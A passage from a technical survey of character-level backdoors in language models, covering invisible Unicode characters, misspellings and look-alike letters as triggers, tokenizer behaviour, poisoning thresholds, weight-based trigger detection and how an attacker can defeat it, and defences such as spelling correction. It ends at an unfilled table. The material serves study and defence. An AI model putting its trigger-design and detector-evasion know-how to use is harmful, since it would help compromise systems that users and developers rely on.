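The individual tokens need not be rare. A multilingual model's training data contains the Cyrillic о in many Russian words, but seldom between "m" and "vie". Similarly, the zero-width space starts with the bytes E2 80, as do the curly apostrophe and the long dash, which are common in web text. If the tokenizer keeps the bytes separate, only the last one, 8B, distinguishes the invisible character from this punctuation. The zero-width non-joiner and the right-to-left override start with the same two bytes and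 end in 8C and AE, so the three invisible characters would share most of their tokens, and a backdoor trained on one might respond to another.

A model whose tokenizer replaces a character with [UNK] also can't write that character, because [UNK] doesn't record which character it replaced. A byte-level model can output the bytes E2 80 8B, which put a real zero-width space in its answer. The hidden marks that Li and colleagues placed in documents depend on this ability, because the fine-tuned model has to reply with invisible characters.

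### How ten tokenizers handle 130 invisible characters

In that work on document marks, Li and colleagues measured how many tokens an invisible character adds. They started with the 235 code points in the Unicode categories Cc and Cf, displayed each in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and removed those that were visible or disturbed the layout, which left 130. They checked that the tokenizer produced a token for each character alone, then compared the number of tokens for the letter A with the number for A followed by the character.

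The table gives the number of characters that added each number of tokens. RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo gave identical results.

| Tokenizer | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo | 0 | 2 | 21 | 12 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 | 13 | 42 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 105 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 105 |
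| T5-small | 6 (ignored) | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-small | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tokenizers that spell characters in bytes need at most four tokens per character, because UTF-8 never uses more than four bytes for one. The invisible Unicode Tags probably account for most of the highest counts, since there are 97 of them and each takes four bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer never needed more than three tokens for a character, so it must have merged some of those bytes. GPT-4o's tokenizer is newer and has a larger vocabulary, but it needed four tokens for 64 of the characters, so a larger vocabulary doesn't always produce shorter sequences.

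Li and colleagues conclude that tokenizers consistently recognise invisible characters, and the evidence is good for byte-based designs. They mislabel Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA as byte-level BPE when both use SentencePiece with byte fallback, but this makes little difference to the counts.

The T5 results are weaker evidence. T5 has no byte fallback, so the one extra token for each of the 124 characters could be the same unknown token. In that case the model could detect that one of the characters was present but not which one. The test counted tokens without recording which ones they were, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

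SentencePiece's clean-up may explain why six characters added nothing in Flan-T5. It turns several zero-width characters into spaces and then drops spaces at the end of the text, which would also explain why T5-small ignored six characters altogether. Li and colleagues suggest instead that Flan-T5's tokenizer merged the characters with the preceding A, but this is less likely.

The counts are probably too low for the number of tokens a trigger adds inside a word. After a single letter A, an invisible character adds only its own tokens, but in the middle of "movie" it also splits one token into two. A character that adds three tokens after A would add four there. The groups of four characters that Li and colleagues used for their marks could add up to 16 tokens without changing the text on screen.

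Emojis can also add extra tokens, so a high token count does not prove that a text contains a hidden character. When Li and colleagues ran the same comparison with 1,376 emojis, about 21% of the results were exactly one extra token, close to the 22% for invisible characters. Emojis added two or three tokens more often than invisible characters did, and four or none less often. A filter that flagged every text with unusually many tokens for its length would catch many harmless messages with emojis.

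The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o shows that results for one model don't necessarily apply to its successor. For any model with a public tokenizer file, a defender can test a suspicious character by encoding a sentence with and without it and comparing the two lists of token numbers. If the lists are identical, the clean-up removed the character. If the list for the altered sentence contains the unknown token's number, the model can't distinguish the character from others outside the vocabulary. If it contains a new sequence of ordinary tokens, the model can be trained to associate that sequence with a particular output. The test has to use the same clean-up settings as the deployed system, because a single option in BERT's tokenizer determines whether a zero-width space disappears or turns the whole word into [UNK].

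## How training ties a rare token to the attacker's output

Ordinary training is enough to plant a backdoor. If the trigger reaches the model as a distinctive token, that token predicts the attacker's label more reliably than any real word predicts a correct label, so the model learns to rely on it.

### The poisoned loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones in the training data. Li and colleagues write the loss on a poisoned dataset as two sums:

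$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(M(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{x_j\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} \ell\big(M(x_j \oplus \tau),\, y_t\big)$$

M is the model, xᵢ is a clean text and yᵢ is its correct label. In the second sum, xⱼ ⊕ τ is a text with the trigger τ added, and y_t is the output the attacker wants. ℓ is the loss on one example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the listed label, so a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01 and 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

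The first sum is low when the model performs its ordinary task well, and the second is low when it produces the attacker's output when the trigger is present. The developer sees only one list of examples, and the training program processes them all the same way.

A model could reduce the second sum by calling every review positive, but the first sum would then rise, because thousands of clean reviews are negative. To keep both sums low, the model has to answer normally unless the trigger is present, so the clean examples make the backdoor conditional. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in an AI agent, found that the backdoor was no longer hidden when the attacker used more poisoned than benign examples.

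In a more extreme case, reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model was supposed to answer in German only when the user's name was Michael. After training on 30,000 examples, it answered in German on 58.7% of prompts with that name when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but on none when all of them were. If the poisoned examples had been plain German answers, training on them alone would presumably have taught the model to write German. They therefore probably carried a subtler signal, and the result may not apply to simple backdoors.

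### A worked example

An example training set has 10,000 clean film reviews, half of them positive. The attacker wants the label "positive", so they add a trigger to 100 negative reviews and label them positive.

The simplest possible classifier has one weight for each token. It adds up the weights of the tokens in a review and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive. The slope of the loss for the weight of token t is

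$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_t} = \sum_{i\,:\,t \in x_i} (p_i - y_i)$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for review i, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. Training moves the weight against the slope. If every prediction starts at 0.5, each positive review that contains the token pushes its weight up by 0.5, and each negative one pushes it down by 0.5.

The word "film" occurs in 3,000 clean reviews, half of them positive, and in 30 poisoned ones, which raise its positive share from 50% to 50.5% (1,530 of 3,030). The trigger token occurs only in the 100 poisoned reviews. The table also includes a trigger that the tokenizer turns into the unknown token, [UNK], which is assumed to occur in 2,000 clean reviews as well, half of them positive.

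| Token | Reviews containing it | Positive share | Push up | Push down | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 3,030 | 50.5% | 765 | 750 | 15 |
| Trigger with its own token | 100 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Trigger read as [UNK] | 2,100 | 52.4% | 550 | 500 | 50 |

At first, training raises the weight of the trigger's token more than three times as fast as that of "film", although "film" occurs in 30 times as many reviews. As the weight of "film" rises, the negative reviews that contain it have a stronger downward effect, and the weight soon settles near zero. No negative review contains the trigger, so its weight keeps rising, at a slowing rate, until the model assigns a probability near 1 to the poisoned reviews' labels or training ends. By then, the trigger outweighs words like "boring" in the same reviews.

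He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, compare this with other shortcuts that models learn. Some models, for example, decide that two sentences contradict each other whenever one contains "nobody" or "never". He and colleagues measure how strongly a token is tied to a label with a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

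Here n is the number of examples containing the token, p̂ is the share of those examples that have the label, and p is the share of the whole dataset that has the label. In the worked example, p is 5,100 out of 10,100. The score is 0 for "film", 1.7 for [UNK] and 9.9 for the trigger's own token.

He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples in four datasets, using rare words as triggers. When they removed every example containing a token whose score was an extreme outlier, they removed all the poisoned examples and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. An attack with fewer poisoned examples would be harder to find this way, because the score of a token that occurs only in poisoned examples grows roughly with the square root of their number.

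Rarity helps the attacker but isn't essential. *BITE* (2022) uses the same score to choose trigger words, picking the words for which poisoning can most strengthen the tie to the target label.

### When the trigger becomes [UNK]

In the worked example, training at first raises the weight of the [UNK] trigger as quickly as that of the trigger with its own token, but 1,000 clean negative reviews soon stop the [UNK] weight from rising. A classifier with one weight per token could not learn the [UNK] backdoor.

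Li and colleagues say their look-alike attack works because a model can easily distinguish [UNK] from known words and tie it to the attacker's output. That is true only if [UNK] is rare in clean text or something else marks the trigger. Their attack met both conditions to some extent, because BERT's tokenizer seldom produces [UNK] from ordinary English and they always put the altered letters at a chosen position, such as the start of the sentence. BERT takes word order into account, so it can learn to respond to an [UNK] at the start and ignore one elsewhere.

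A whole-word vocabulary produces [UNK] far more often, so an attacker would probably need to put the trigger in a fixed position, use several unknown words in a row or poison more examples. A trigger with its own sequence of bytes avoids this problem.

### Where a real model stores the connection

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and processes it through many layers that all tokens share. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, measured how far embeddings moved when BERT was trained on film reviews, 10% of them poisoned. Some triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "bb". When the researchers trained only the embeddings, the embeddings of these rare triggers moved almost 0.1 further on average than those of clean tokens. When they inserted triggers without changing any labels, the embeddings moved much less, so the false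 labels caused most of the movement.

When they trained the whole model, the gap shrank to about 0.01, which suggests that the shared layers had learned much of the connection. Another of their tests supports this. In a model triggered by a sentence, they reset the embeddings of suspicious tokens to their pre-poisoning values, and the attack still succeeded 99.88% of the time. When they instead replaced those embeddings with the embedding of a meaningless padding token, success fell to 4.91%. The later layers evidently still responded to the original embeddings.

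Khilar found the same thing more directly by planting backdoors in small models while keeping the embeddings fixed. The training data also included examples with correct answers that began with "Quartz tally:" or "Safety ledger:", so neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" alone predicted a wrong answer. The models still learned to respond to "Quartz ledger:".

A tokenizer may split an invisible character into bytes, some of which also occur in common punctuation. A model that can learn "Quartz ledger:" as a combination can presumably learn a sequence of three bytes in the same way.

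### How much poison a backdoor needs

The best-known estimate comes from Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, who found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. Each document contained some real text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and 250 documents produced an increase of more than 200.

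The worked example shows why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their percentage. If the developer adds another 90,000 clean reviews, all the reviews containing the trigger are still labeled positive, because none of the new ones contains it. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Their fitted curve implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples.

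The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. A 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, cut the number from 90 to 20. Attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack requires a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data.

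The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 for a backdoor that makes a model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". For the hidden tool calls in *SilentCall*, no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success in 161 training runs, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at around 1,000 examples.

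Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's command even after the developer had trained it further on clean data. One trigger was a row of ten half-width Japanese full stops (U+FF61), which ordinary text doesn't contain. The other was any file path that included the word "anthropic".

The largest model had 4 billion parameters. When 0.1% of its training text was poisoned, it ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the path, but on only 10.5% of those containing the full stops. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the full stops worked on 1.4% of prompts.

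The rarer trigger was therefore much weaker. The comparison isn't exact, because the path was part of the user's request while the full stops appeared in unrelated material. Still, a trigger that is easy to learn may not control a complex action after further training.

Further training on clean examples can also weaken a backdoor, even though they don't contain the trigger. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero, probably by changing the layers that all tokens share. But a short round of clean training may do little. When Khilar gave backdoored models one more pass over clean data, 99% of attacks still worked.

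Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number holds for still larger models or more complex behaviours. The finding's relevance to character-level triggers is an inference, because Souly and colleagues used only visible strings. The trigger in the 250-document experiment was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the trigger for switching to German was three Latin words.

The inference is reasonable if the tokenizer gives a zero-width space or a Cyrillic о its own token sequence, because the model then receives something as distinctive as SUDO. If the tokenizer deletes the character, no number of poisoned documents is enough. If it replaces the character with [UNK], the number needed probably depends on how often clean text also produces [UNK].

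### Reading the trigger from the weights

Training has to change a model's weights to make it respond to a trigger, so a defender may be able to find the trigger in the weights. Khilar showed in November 2026 that this can work without running the suspect model.

The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model fine-tuned from the same original. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the difference would affect the way a layer processes that token:

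$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \big\rVert$$

In this formula, ΔW is the difference in one weight matrix, x_l[k] is the typical form in which token k reaches layer l, and 𝓜_l is the group of matrices Khilar examined in that layer. Multiplying ΔW by x_l[k] gives the change in the layer's response to the token, and the double bars denote the size of that change.

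Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how many standard deviations each token's result was from its average across clean models. On three backdoors, Khilar tested the method both with and without this correction, and it found the trigger every time with the correction and never without it.

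Khilar settled on the procedure before the final tests. In those tests, the procedure ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so chance is an implausible explanation. A defender could then try phrases containing that token to find the full trigger.

The conditions favoured the method, however, because the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples and the largest model had only about half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method found neither of the two triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

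All of the triggers were visible phrases, such as "Pelican dossier:", and none was character-level. The procedure also keeps only candidates made of at least three letters, because punctuation and fragments of words otherwise fill the top of the ranking. That filter would remove a zero-width space or a single Cyrillic letter even if it ranked first. A misspelling might leave a long enough fragment, such as the "ive" in "moive", but that fragment also occurs in many ordinary words. To look for character-level triggers, a defender would have to relax the filter and check many more false leads.

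## Misspellings as triggers and the problem of accidental activation

A misspelling is the simplest character-level trigger, because anyone can type one on an ordinary keyboard. People also misspell words by accident, so a backdoor that responds to a misspelling will sometimes fire when no attacker is involved.

### Edits and edit distance

Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, lists four ways to alter a word and applies them to "films". Inserting a letter gives "fillms", deleting one gives "film", swapping two neighbours gives "filsm" and replacing one gives "fills". Typists make the same four errors by accident. They hit a neighbouring key instead of the right one or along with it, miss a key, or press two keys in the wrong order because their hands are not coordinated (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical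 Errors*, 2025).

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter edits that turns one word into another. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, allows only insertions, deletions and replacements, so "moive" is two edits from "movie". Under a variant that also allows swaps of adjacent letters, the distance is one. With swaps included, an attacker limited to one edit can still turn "movie" into 285 other strings of lowercase English letters: 5 by deletion, 4 by swap, 125 by replacement and 151 by insertion. The limit of three edits that Chen and colleagues set is loose for short words, since three replacements turn "bad" into "fun".

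### Three designs

The simplest design uses one fixed misspelling, such as "moive", in every poisoned example. The trigger is easy to learn because the model receives the same tokens each time. However, a defender who notices the misspelling in one example can search for it and find the rest.

Another design fixes the position and varies the misspelling. Chen and colleagues' basic character trigger randomly edits the first, middle or last word of a text, for example changing "But" to "buut", "offers" to "offes" or "static" to "stadic". They tested it on IMDB film reviews, Amazon product reviews and SST-5, a set of single sentences from film reviews graded from very negative to very positive. They used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, for IMDB and Amazon, and a large BERT model for SST-5. With the trigger in the last word, the attack success rate was 98.9% on IMDB,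 92.3% on Amazon and 99.8% on SST-5.

These rates come from Chen and colleagues' main experiments, in which they added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the final dataset was poisoned. They also report that their basic triggers reached 100% success with 2% of SST-5 poisoned, and they credit the triggers' "static patterns". Their fixed words and sentences fit that description better than misspellings that change each time, so the 2% figure may not apply to misspellings.

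Chen and colleagues say the model learns to associate the unknown token with the target label. This explanation fits the LSTM, but BERT's tokenizer splits most English misspellings into fragments, which vary from one random edit to the next. The BERT model probably learned a broader cue, such as an oddly split word at the end of a sentence. An ordinary typing error in the same place could then activate the backdoor.

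A third design turns one real word into another. Sun changes "The film's hero is a bore" to "The film's her is a bore", and prefers such edits to typos because people are less likely to notice them and more tokenizers preserve them. Changing "book" to "books" also keeps most of the meaning, but this trigger fails on systems that reduce words to a common form before processing them.

Sun tested character edits on BERT with SST-2, a version of the film-review data with only positive and negative labels. The attack success rate was 92.13%, compared with 100% for word and sentence triggers, and clean accuracy fell from 92.85% to 91.92%. Sun attributes the lower success rate to the difficulty of preserving a word's meaning when its letters change. It may also be lower because real words appear in clean reviews with both labels, which weakens their association with the attacker's label. Sun does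 not report the poisoning rate or the edited words, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### How often a trigger would fire by accident

Suppose people type a particular misspelling once in every million words. If q is this frequency and n is the number of words in a text, the chance that the text contains the misspelling at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n \approx nq$$

where the approximation holds if nq is small. For a 200-word comment, P is about 0.02%. A site that receives ten million such comments a day should therefore expect about 2,000 accidental firings.

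The table repeats the calculation for other triggers, assuming that one word in 100 is unknown to the tokenizer, that "ideal" occurs 20 times per million words, and that the backdoor activates whenever the trigger appears and at no other time.

| Trigger | Chance per 200-word comment | Accidental firings per 10 million comments |
|---|---|---|
| One misspelling, once per million words | 0.02% | 2,000 |
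| Any unknown word, anywhere | 86.6% | 8.66 million |
| Any unknown word in the last position | 1% | 100,000 |
| The real word "ideal", anywhere | 0.4% | 40,000 |
| Two misspellings, each once per million words | 0.000004% | 0.4 |

An attacker could not keep a backdoor hidden if it fired on any unknown word, because it would affect most comments. Requiring the unknown word to be in a fixed position cuts the number of firings by a factor of almost 90, but the remaining 100,000 a day is still a lot. The share of unknown words also depends on the source. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes a comparison in which the share was highest in tweets and lower in more carefully edited text, such as Wikipedia articles.

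By contrast, the 2,000 firings from a single rare misspelling would be hard to notice. If the backdoor labels comments negative and half of them are negative anyway, only about 1,000 labels would be wrong. A model with 93% clean accuracy would mislabel 700,000 comments in the same set for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A moderator who checked 1,000 random comments would have only an 18% chance of seeing the trigger at all.

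How often a misspelling appears depends on the topic as well as the spelling. On a film site, "movie" might be one word in 200. If people typed it as "moive" once in 2,000 attempts, the misspelling would appear 2.5 times per million words and activate the backdoor about 5,000 times a day. An attacker who estimated the misspelling's frequency from general web text would underestimate the number of activations.

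The figure for two misspellings comes from multiplying 0.02% by itself, which gives about one firing every two and a half days. This assumes the misspellings are independent, meaning that a comment with one is no more likely than any other comment to contain the second. But errors cluster because some people type in a hurry, are still learning the language or never check their spelling. If 1% of comments with the first misspelling also contained the second, there would be 20 firings a day, or 50 times as many.

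Clustering has the opposite effect on a single misspelling. Someone who types "moive" five times in one comment sets off the backdoor in only that comment, so fewer comments contain the trigger than the formula predicts. The same applies to the 86.6% in the table, because unknown words also tend to cluster.

### Measured rates for word triggers

Attackers have long combined several features into one trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes earlier attacks that required several common words in the same sentence, but argues that they were still not stealthy enough.

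The full results of *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* show how much each extra trigger word reduces false activation. They cover three backdoored open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary words from a specialist field, which could appear anywhere in a query. One medical trigger was "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug, and another was "memory" together with "care". None of the triggers was a misspelling, so the results serve only as a comparison for misspelled triggers. The table gives ranges across the three models, and the ranges for attack success also cover three fields.

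| Words in trigger | Attack success rate | False activation on 5,000 general queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% to 96.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% to 98.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2% to 98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% to 98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers were better for the attacker on both measures, but adding a second word reduced false activations less than it would have if the two words acted independently. If each word alone caused a false activation 1% of the time, two independent words together should do so 0.01% of the time. The measured rate was 20 to 30 times higher.

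One likely reason is that a backdoor can also activate on text that doesn't contain the trigger. General queries hardly ever mention donepezil, so many of the activations with the single-word trigger probably came from text that only resembled it. The arithmetic for misspellings leaves out these errors. If they occurred in 0.1% of comments, they would add 10,000 false activations per ten million comments, five times as many as the misspelling itself would cause.

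Small tests can't rule out accidental activation. If a backdoored model never fired on 5,000 ordinary queries, its true rate of accidental firing could still be as high as 0.06% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 6,000 firings per ten million comments.

### A backdoor that relies on users' mistakes

Some attackers want accidental activation. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor for a dense retriever, a search system that converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. When a question contains a grammatical error, the backdoored system tends to return the attacker's passages, which could be spam or hate speech. The victims supply the trigger themselves, as they do with Krčo and colleagues' voice backdoor.

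The attacker first adds grammatical errors to both the question and the correct passage in some training pairs. Each passage still answers its question, so there are no false labels to find, but the retriever learns to match questions that contain errors with passages that contain errors. The attacker then adds unrelated passages with similar errors to the collection that the system searches.

Long and colleagues took their errors from a collection of essays by learners of English, which sorts mistakes into 27 types. Most are wrong forms or wrong choices of real words, as in "What college do John Nash went to?" They added 10,000 altered passages to a collection of 21 million from Wikipedia and ran tests with five sets of questions. They counted an attack as successful if at least one altered passage appeared in the top five results.

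The success rate was between 0.3% and 1.5% for correctly written questions and between 8.8% and 52.2% for questions with errors. Accuracy on correctly written questions barely changed. On questions people had typed into Google, for instance, the right passage appeared in the top five 67.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a clean retriever.

Even a clean system might retrieve passages with errors more often when the question has errors. In a test of this on another retriever, Contriever, questions with errors led the clean version to return an altered passage in the top five 1.6% of the time and the backdoored version 8.9%, so most of the effect came from the poisoning.

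Long and colleagues emphasise that the altered passages made up only 0.048% of the collection. But the attack also required poisoning 20% of the retriever's training pairs, which is far harder than adding pages to a collection drawn from the web. The attack is therefore more plausible for someone who supplies the training data or the finished retriever than for someone who can only publish web pages.

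How many people a backdoor triggered by misspellings would affect depends on how often they make mistakes. Long and colleagues cite figures, based on data from the proofreading company Grammarly, of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 in social media posts. If search queries had the same rate as emails and mistakes were independent, 77% of ten-word queries would contain at least one. That is probably too high for short queries, but even a much lower rate would expose many users.

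### What ordinary typos do to a clean model

A developer needs realistic typos to estimate false activation before release. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program, MulTypo, that generates them from keyboard layouts. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, swaps adjacent letters only if different hands type them, and alters long words more often than short ones. "Moive" for "movie" fits the swapping rule because the left hand types v and the right hand types i. On average, English-speaking judges rated 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 sentences with random edits.

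An attacker therefore has to balance the risk of accidental activation against the risk of being noticed. A random string such as "mqvie" should activate the backdoor by accident less often than a natural typo such as "moive", but it looks stranger to anyone who reads the training data.

Zhao and colleagues also tested 18 open models on the typos. Performance fell in all three model families, with the largest drops on tasks that required reasoning. The Qwen models' average score on a multilingual reading test fell from just over 50% to about 45% when one word in ten contained a typo. A developer who looks for a backdoor by adding typos to test inputs should therefore expect some wrong answers from any model, and needs to compare the results with those of a model known to have no backdoor.

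In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how a typo changes a language model's activations. An activation is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token, and it can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. They replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and compared the activations with those for the clean prompts. At the typo, the arrow turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, while its length hardly changed. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of that effect remained.

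The models' behaviour changed much less. In a separate test with several typos per prompt, another language model compared 594 pairs of answers to clean and altered prompts. It judged that the models understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs and gave equivalent answers in 76.6%. Some of these prompts had a typo in every second word, far more than most people make.

David and colleagues planted no backdoors, but their results suggest why misspellings work as triggers. Even a single replaced letter produces a strong internal signal that a clean model mostly ignores when it answers. Poisoned training only has to connect that signal to the attacker's output. The signal fades quickly, so this may be harder when the trigger is far from the end of a long prompt, unless training also teaches the model to carry the signal forward.

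### Spelling correction as a defence

A spelling corrector replaces words that aren't in its dictionary with the most likely words that are. If it changes "moive" to "movie" before the text reaches the model, it removes the trigger. It can also remove misspellings from training data, though the poisoned examples keep their false labels. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Sperduti and Moreo note that companies often correct text before processing it, simply to improve accuracy.

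The correction may be wrong. "Offes" is one edit from both "offers" and "offs". If the corrector always changed it to "offs" in both the training data and the inputs, the real word "offs" could serve as the trigger instead.

A corrector must also handle words it doesn't recognise. Sperduti and Moreo describe three options tried in one system: keep the word, replace it with a neutral one, or pass it to a more general corrector. Keeping unknown words preserves unusual names but may also preserve a trigger, while replacing them removes both.

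Spelling correction is especially likely to change names wrongly, because many differ by one letter from a more common name or word, such as "Jon" and "John". Correction can also break working code. For example, the web standard HTTP has a field officially spelled "Referer", a misspelling of "referrer", and a server will not recognize the field if a program sends the correct spelling.

Correction can also erase dialect and regional spelling. "Labor" and "labour" are both correct, and a novelist may misspell a character's speech on purpose. Sperduti and Moreo add that errors can help identify a writer. Someone who types "allñow" for "allow" may be using a Spanish keyboard, where ñ is next to l. People also stretch words, as in "wooow", to show strong feeling, so correcting them could remove evidence that a sentiment classifier needs.

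A dictionary check misses edits that produce real words, such as "her", "ideal" and "books". A grammar checker may flag "The film's her is a bore". Sun ran a grammar checker on poisoned examples that contained rare strings such as "cf" and found almost all of them, but expected natural-looking triggers to be much harder to detect. Real-word triggers also cause more false activations, because people use real words far more often than any one misspelling.

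Rewriting the whole text can remove errors that a spelling corrector misses. In a test with a smaller collection of passages, Long and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase questions that contained grammatical errors. The share of questions that returned an attacker's passage in the top five fell from 6.59% to 0.10%, slightly below the 0.15% for questions that never contained errors. They still consider the defence impractical, partly because developers would have to anticipate the attack. Their test suggests that developers would not have to, since the instruction to ChatGPT did not mention errors or a trigger. Their other objection, that paraphrasing may change what the user meant, is stronger. Paraphrasing also would not remove every real-word edit. If an attacker changed "I enjoyed the film" to "I enjoyed the films", ChatGPT could not tell from the sentence that the writer meant only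 one film.

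## Look-alike letters as triggers

Unlike misspellings, look-alike letters are rarely noticed by readers or typed by accident. Researchers have used them as triggers in text classifiers, translation systems and image generators, often with success rates above 95%. But software can easily detect them, and text that mixes alphabets for ordinary reasons can activate the backdoor unintentionally.

### The 2021 attack on a comment filter

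In *Hidden Backdoors*, Li and colleagues took their replacement letters from the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters. Deng and colleagues report that the list contains about 5,000 single characters. They could display 4,666 of these, which they sorted into 1,313 groups of look-alikes. Most groups had ten members or fewer, but the largest had 71, so an attacker may have dozens of substitutes for one letter.

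In the main experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in a filter for abusive comments. From a public collection of 159,571 labelled comments, they took all 16,225 abusive ones and the same number of harmless ones. They set aside a tenth of these 32,450 comments for testing and trained BERT on the rest. The poisoned examples were abusive comments with a few letters replaced and the label changed to harmless, so anyone who knew the trigger could get abuse past the filter.

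The trigger was a run of one to five characters at the front, middle or rear of a comment. In "The movie was good", a three-letter trigger at the front replaces all of "The", and one at the rear replaces the "ood" in "good". If one of the replacement characters isn't in the tokenizer's vocabulary, the model receives "[UNK] movie was good" for the front trigger or "the movie was [UNK]" for the rear one.

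The table shows the attack success rate when 3% of the training examples (876 comments) were poisoned.

| Letters replaced | Front | Middle | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

The second letter made the largest difference, and the fourth and fifth added little. The drop in the middle column from four letters to five is probably due to chance, since it amounts to about 13 comments if the test used all of the roughly 1,600 abusive comments set aside.

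Li and colleagues measured performance on clean comments with AUC, the probability that the filter scores a random abusive comment as more abusive than a random harmless one. AUC was 94.80% for the clean model and between 94.21% and 95.32% for the 15 backdoored ones, so the owner would not have noticed the backdoor from this measure.

The attack also worked with far less poisoned data. With three look-alike letters at the front, it succeeded 97.91% of the time when only 87 comments (0.3% of the training set) were poisoned.

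Li and colleagues don't report how often a clean model passed the same altered comments. Ordinary errors may therefore account for part of the lowest figures in the table, but they are very unlikely to explain a rate of 98%.

### Translation and question answering

For translation, Li and colleagues took a model trained on 40.8 million English-French sentence pairs and trained it further on data that included poisoned pairs. In each poisoned pair, they replaced the first three letters or digits of the English sentence with randomly chosen look-alikes. They also added a French sentence before the correct translation to tell readers that more information about the election was available "on our website". Keeping the rest of the translation correct would make the addition more believable.

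When 0.05% of the sentence pairs were poisoned, or 20,421 pairs, the added sentence appeared in nearly all of 1,000 test translations. That is over 200 times the number of examples in the attack that used 87 comments. Translation quality on clean text did not fall. The backdoored models averaged 0.32 points above the clean model's 44.03 on BLEU, which scores similarity to human translations.

The third task was to find the answer to a question in a passage. Li and colleagues added the sentence "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" to the passage and look-alike letters to the question, and trained the model to answer from the added sentence. The backdoored model answered "apple" instead of 57.6% when asked what percentage of students at the University of Notre Dame study abroad. This attack is harder than the one on the comment filter because the attacker has to alter the passage as well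 as the question.

The best-known figures from *Hidden Backdoors* are in its abstract, which combines the results of two triggers. The second trigger is a model-written sentence that replaces or follows part of the original text.

| Task | Success rate in the abstract | Trigger it belongs to | Result for look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
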